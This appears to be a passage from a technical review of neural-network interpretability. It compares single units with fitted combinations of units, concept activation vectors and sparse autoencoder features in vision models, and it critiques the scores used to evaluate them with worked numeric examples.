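In earlier tests, units that respond to few images were no easier for people to understand, and neither were units whose activation is concentrated in one part of the map. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel's *Measuring per-unit interpretability at scale without humans* proposed a machine score to replace human participants.

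A program can attempt the participants' task using a measure of how similar two images look. Suppose one new photograph has an average similarity of 0.7 to the strongly activating references and 0.4 to the weakly activating ones, while the other has 0.5 and 0.6. The differences are 0.3 and −0.1, so the program chooses the first photograph. Repeating this with many pairs gives a proportion of correct answers for the unit, as it does with people.

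To validate such a score, researchers need to compare it with people's accuracy on individual units. Comparing network averages would be a weak test, because they barely differ, while units within a network differ considerably.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) represents a unit's example images as points in a space of meanings, then calculates how clear their common theme is and whether they fall into several distinct groups. It also compares these scores with people's judgements in user studies.

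Any such score depends on which similarities its measure captures. For example, CLIP made the ResNet-50 unit for triangles look more mixed than it was.

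## Do combinations of units represent concepts better than single units?

People who have seen a unit's strongest responses often can't predict its weaker ones. One possible reason is that the unit is only one of several that together represent a concept. Researchers can test this by scoring a weighted combination of units, called a direction, the same way they score a single unit. They find directions either by fitting them to labelled images or by searching the activations for structure without labels.

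### Fitting a combination to a concept

In *Net2Vec* (2018), Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi fitted directions to Broden's concepts. Their method keeps Network Dissection's threshold T<sub>k</sub> for each unit and adds a weight w<sub>k</sub>:

S(x) = Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>k</sub> · [A<sub>k</sub>(x) > T<sub>k</sub>]

The bracket is 1 where unit k exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere. Training adjusts the weights so that S is high on pixels that show the concept and low on the rest. A second version averages each activation map and learns weights that predict whether an image contains the concept. Fong and Vedaldi fitted the first version to 682 concepts and the second to 1,189.

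The dog unit from the rotation example shows why a combination might help. Its activations are 1.7 standard deviations higher on dogs than elsewhere, and its IoU is about 0.095. If other units respond to dogs just as strongly but make independent errors, averaging them with the dog unit keeps the signal and cancels some of the noise.

| Units averaged | Signal, in standard deviations | IoU |
|---|---|---|
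| 1 | 1.7 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 0.51 |

Real units share some of their errors, so the gains would be smaller.

A combination of units can put all its weight on one unit, so outscoring a single unit on the images used for fitting is weak evidence that the combination represents the concept better. With 256 weights and a constant, a linear classifier can separate almost any 257 images into any two groups. Choosing the best of 256 units can also overfit, but much less. A fair comparison requires choosing the unit and fitting the weights on the same images, then scoring both on new ones.

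On validation images, the combination of units did better than the best single unit for most concepts. In *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’*, Fong and Vedaldi report gains of up to 0.4 in IoU and 0.5 in classification accuracy. Half of the images in the classification test contained the concept, so guessing would score 0.5, and a gain of 0.5 means that the best unit did no better than guessing while the combination was almost perfect.

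A single unit still did better than a combination for a noticeable minority of concepts. In the segmentation test, most of these concepts covered only about 1% of an image, which is less than two of the 169 positions in a conv5 map. Others had too few training images. In the classification test, nearly all the concepts for which the single unit did better had fewer than 100 training images. We would expect this pattern if the combinations overfit, so it doesn't show that the network stores these concepts in single units.

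### How many units does a concept need?

Fong and Vedaldi also fitted combinations limited to the units with the largest weights. Average classification accuracy levelled off at about 40 to 50 units in every convolutional layer of AlexNet. Segmentation results varied more by concept. In conv5, the scores for airplanes and sofas kept improving with more units, while those for birds and cows peaked with a few units and then fell slightly. For bottles and chairs, a single unit scored higher than any larger set, though all the scores were low.

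*Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses a 16-unit version of Net2Vec as a baseline, following Fong and Vedaldi's recommendation for objects. Sixteen units are about 6% of conv5. In Bau's ablation experiment, each class depended mostly on a similar share, 4% of the units in a VGG-16 layer. Both figures suggest a sparse code, but the Net2Vec figure comes from fitted weights, which, unlike ablation, don't show that the network uses the units.

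In some cases, the top images for a fitted direction also match the concept better than those for the best single unit. The best single unit for trains is unit 96 in conv5, but the first train appears only 27th among the images that activate it most. Most of the top images for the fitted direction show trains or similar-looking things, such as buses.

### What shared units have in common

Thirteen conv5 units reached an IoU above 0.15 for more than one concept on both the training and validation images. Four of them show how much these cases differ.

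| Unit | Concepts, with validation IoU |
|---|---|
| 66 | sheep 0.21, horse 0.21, cow 0.20 |
| 32 | swimming pool 0.31, aquarium 0.26, pool table 0.26 |
| 55 | tunnel 0.21, washer 0.18 |
| 248 | labyrinth 0.28, swirly 0.18, bicycle 0.18, steering wheel 0.15, paisley 0.15 |

Fong and Vedaldi think unit 66 responds to the torso of a grazing animal and unit 248 to circular, swirling patterns. Unit 32 may respond to expanses of blue or green, and unit 55 to round openings. If so, each of these units detects one broad feature rather than being polysemantic, and it matches several concepts because Broden has no label for that feature.

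Sharing looks much more common if every concept is assigned to its best unit, however poor the match. In conv1, this spreads 682 concepts over 64 units, an average of more than ten per unit. Unit 19 is the best unit for 25 concepts, but its IoU is 0.25 for aquariums, 0.016 or less for half of the 25, and 0 for waves. Network Dissection instead finds the best concept for each unit. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows for sparse autoencoders that these two kinds of matching can disagree.

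### Directions from example images

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, find a direction in a layer's activations for a concept the researcher chooses, such as stripes. The researcher collects images of stripes and a set of random images, then trains a linear classifier on the layer's activations to tell the two sets apart. The concept activation vector is the direction in which the classifier's score for stripes rises fastest. The researcher then measures whether a small step in that direction raises the network's score for a class such as "zebra", and reports the share of zebra images for which it does. Since any two sets of images yield some direction, the researcher repeats the procedure with different random images to test whether the result is consistent.

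O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) instead start with the images that most activate a single unit, cluster them by the activations of the whole layer, and use the centre of each cluster as a direction. This method doesn't require labelled images.

The two methods can give different directions for the same concept, because a classifier is trained to distinguish the concept's images from comparison images, while a cluster's centre also reflects what the two sets have in common. Suppose a layer of three units gives (7, 5, 0) for cats and (7, 0, 5) for cars, so the first unit responds to both. Projecting onto the cat cluster's centre, scaled to length 1, gives 8.6 for cats and 5.7 for cars, because the centre includes the first unit. A classifier that separates cats from cars would ignore that unit and use the difference between the other two, which is 5 for cats and −5 for cars.

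### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions in a whole layer at once, without labels or a starting unit. It learns to rewrite each activation vector v as a sum of a few features from a large set:

f = ReLU(W<sub>enc</sub>(v − b) + c)

v′ = W<sub>dec</sub>f + b

loss = ‖v − v′‖² + λ Σ<sub>j</sub> f<sub>j</sub>

Each number in f is the strength of one feature, and the corresponding column of W<sub>dec</sub> is that feature's direction. Training sets both weight matrices and the constants b and c. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the reconstruction v′. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which encourages the autoencoder to reconstruct each vector from few features. Other versions drop the second term and keep only the k strongest features.

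Suppose a layer has two units. The first responds to cats and lamps, and the second to cars and lamps. An autoencoder with three features can represent each object with a separate feature.

| Image shows | Units 1 and 2 | Cat, car and lamp features |
|---|---|---|
| a cat | 5, 0 | 5, 0, 0 |
| a car | 0, 5 | 0, 5, 0 |
| a lamp | 3, 4 | 0, 0, 5 |

With b = 0 and c = (0, 0, −12.5), the encoder computes these values, to the nearest decimal, as follows:

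- cat = ReLU(v<sub>1</sub> − 0.75v<sub>2</sub>)
- car = ReLU(v<sub>2</sub> − 1.33v<sub>1</sub>)
- lamp = ReLU(2.5v<sub>1</sub> + 2.5v<sub>2</sub> − 12.5)

The decoder turns a lamp value of 5 back into 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). An autoencoder that only copied the two units would also reconstruct (3, 4) perfectly, but its feature values would sum to 7 instead of 5. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the copied units and 0.5 for the lamp feature, so training favours the lamp feature even without lamp labels.

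The penalty also makes the best solution slightly underestimate the lamp feature. Lowering the feature from 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the reconstruction error but reduces the penalty by 0.005.

### Curve detectors that no single unit shows

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of GoogLeNet, with two to eight times as many features as units. The network's curve detectors were a good test because researchers had already studied them and knew that no unit covered certain orientations. Gorton tested the features on artificial curves of many angles and radii. Some features closely matched the known units, and others detected curves at several of the missing orientations.

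Some units also split into simpler features. Unit 359 in the layer "mixed3b" responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder represented it mainly with one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, the third feature weakened and the other two grew stronger, which suggests the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder. Unit 376, which prefers boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one for fur.

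These results come from a convolutional network, and Gorton compares each feature directly with the most similar unit by showing them side by side. But Gorton presents the results as examples rather than a systematic test, so they don't show how often a feature improves on the most similar unit.

They also depend on which units the autoencoder is trained on. In "mixed3b", Gorton first used only the branch with 5-by-5 filters, assuming that each feature would stay within one branch. An autoencoder trained on all branches suggested that many features spread across several. Even the feature most concentrated in the 5-by-5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) studies this question further in the same network.

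### A score for features and units

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) compared features with units more systematically in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, using a version of CLIP built on a vision transformer. Their monosemanticity score measures how similar the images that activate a unit are to each other. To compute it, they rescale the unit's activations to run from 0 to 1, then average the DINOv2 similarity of all pairs of images, weighting each pair by the product of its two activations.

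In the 11th layer, the best raw unit scored 0.01. The best feature scored 0.61 when the autoencoder had as many features as the layer had units, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. A variant that learns nested sets of features reached 0.84 with only as many features as units. In the network's last layer, about 90% of this variant's features scored higher than the original units, again with equal numbers of features and units. So the gains don't come only from having more features to choose from.

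Participants saw the top 16 images for each of two features or units and chose the more uniform set. Their choices matched the score 79% of the time, rising from 56% when the two scores were nearly equal to 94% when they were furthest apart.

But the way the team rescaled activations puts raw units at a disadvantage. These units have no ReLU, so their values can be negative. Suppose 1% of images show parrots, any two parrot images have a similarity of 0.9, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. A feature that responds only to parrots scores 0.9. Now take a raw unit that gives 10 for parrots, −10 for one other image, and about 0 for the rest. After rescaling, parrots get a weight of 1 and almost all other images get 0.5. The unit scores about 0.0004, although its top images are also all parrots. A fairer baseline would set negative activations to zero before rescaling. The features may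 well be better than the units, but we can't tell by how much from the gap between 0.01 and 0.61.

The team also connected CLIP to a language model and raised the value of a single feature for pencils, which turned a love poem into a poem about pencils. This shows that the feature's direction affects the output, but not that it works better than a single unit. Testing that would require making the same change to the unit that best represents pencils.

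### Newer tests in vision transformers

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) matched the features of autoencoders trained on CLIP and DINOv2 to concepts that people had labelled in images. Groups of features matched the concepts better than single features did, so the question Net2Vec raised about units also applies to features. One reason is that an autoencoder may split a concept across features. Suppose 100 images show a bird with a striped belly, and one feature fires on 60 of them while another fires on the other 40. If neither fires on any other image, the first feature has an F1 of 0.75 and the two together have an F1 of 1.

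Features that match the label for stripes could be responding to something that usually accompanies stripes. To test this, the team made pairs of pictures that differ in exactly one attribute, such as a solid or a striped belly, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as expected. Larger sets of features matched the labels better but tended to do worse on this test, and sets of moderate size gave the best balance between the two.

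In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested whether a description of a feature predicts its activations. A captioning model described each of 16 patches in an image, and a language model used the captions to guess what the feature responds to, then predicted its activation on patches of new images. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true values. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision transformer and dataset, the autoencoders reconstructed 89% to 99% of the variance in the activations, but the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee features that are easy to describe, though poor captions could also lower the scores.

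In the same experiments, the monosemanticity score was never above 0.11 and didn't correlate with the new score. This may be partly because the formula that Pach and colleagues print divides by the number of image pairs, not by their total weight. With that formula, a feature that fires for few images must score near 0 however similar the images are. Pach and colleagues report scores near 1, so they presumably divided by the total weight. If Chiaburu and colleagues used the printed formula, their sparsest features would score lowest. Those features did score lowest, between 0.0004 and 0.015, even though the same autoencoders had some of the best scores for descriptions.

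### Are the features the network's own?

Unlike a network's own units, an autoencoder's features depend partly on how the autoencoder was trained. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that autoencoders trained on the same language model's activations learn partly different features when they start from different random weights. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists this instability and duplicate features among the method's known failures. Researchers could train several autoencoders and keep only the features that recur, which would make the results more reliable but could discard real features that are hard to find.

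The number of features is another arbitrary choice. A small set might have one feature for lamps and a larger set one for each type of lamp, with no way to say which is correct. Leask and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that there is no single right size. A larger set is also more likely to match any given concept by chance. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

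Whatever its size, the autoencoder fails to capture part of the layer's activations. In one layer of CLIP, Pach and colleagues reconstructed 67% of the variance with their usual limit of 20 active features, 75% with a limit of 50, and 31% with a limit of one, though lower limits generally gave higher monosemanticity scores. Because the reconstruction is incomplete, passing it to the next layer changes the network's computation even before anyone edits a feature. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the original activations and adding only the change from the edited feature, but the part the autoencoder missed remains unexplained.

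A sparse autoencoder that reconstructs activations well may still not recover the true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. In the simplest case, where every feature was equally common, one popular type of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. Another type recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, which the team considers more realistic, the best type recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common features.

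The team then trained autoencoders on language models while holding some of their weights at or near random values. These scored almost as well as ordinary autoencoders:

| | Constrained | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding concepts with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The results show that high scores on these tests are weak evidence of having found the network's own features, even though keeping directions "near random" still allows a good deal of learning. In one version, each feature's direction could move until its cosine with the starting direction fell to 0.8. It could then reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Other versions, however,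 fixed the directions or the encoder's weights completely.

The language model in these experiments had been trained, but Heap and colleagues (2025) applied autoencoders to language models with random weights. They found features that scored about as well on automatic tests of interpretability as those from trained models. Some of the structure probably comes from the input, as with the face-selective positions in untrained image networks. To measure what a convolutional network has learned, researchers would have to compare its features with those from an untrained copy.

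### Where single units still compete

Single units remain a strong baseline when labelled examples are scarce, because a fitted combination can easily do worse on new images. Single units are also hard to improve on when the network already has one dedicated to the concept. For example, several of Gorton's curve features closely match units that researchers had found years earlier, so the autoencoder adds little for those orientations.

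The case for studying combinations of units is stronger in the parts of transformers that have no ReLU, where the directions of single units are only slightly special. It is also stronger when comparing networks. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) warns that scores for raw units can hide differences between models, because superposition affects some models more than others, so it uses autoencoder features instead.

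Single units have a practical advantage for ablation. Setting a channel to zero leaves the rest of the layer unchanged. Removing a feature learned by an autoencoder subtracts a mixture of many channels, and the effect depends on whether the autoencoder estimated the feature's direction and strength correctly. An experiment comparing the two should remove the same amount of activation in each case.
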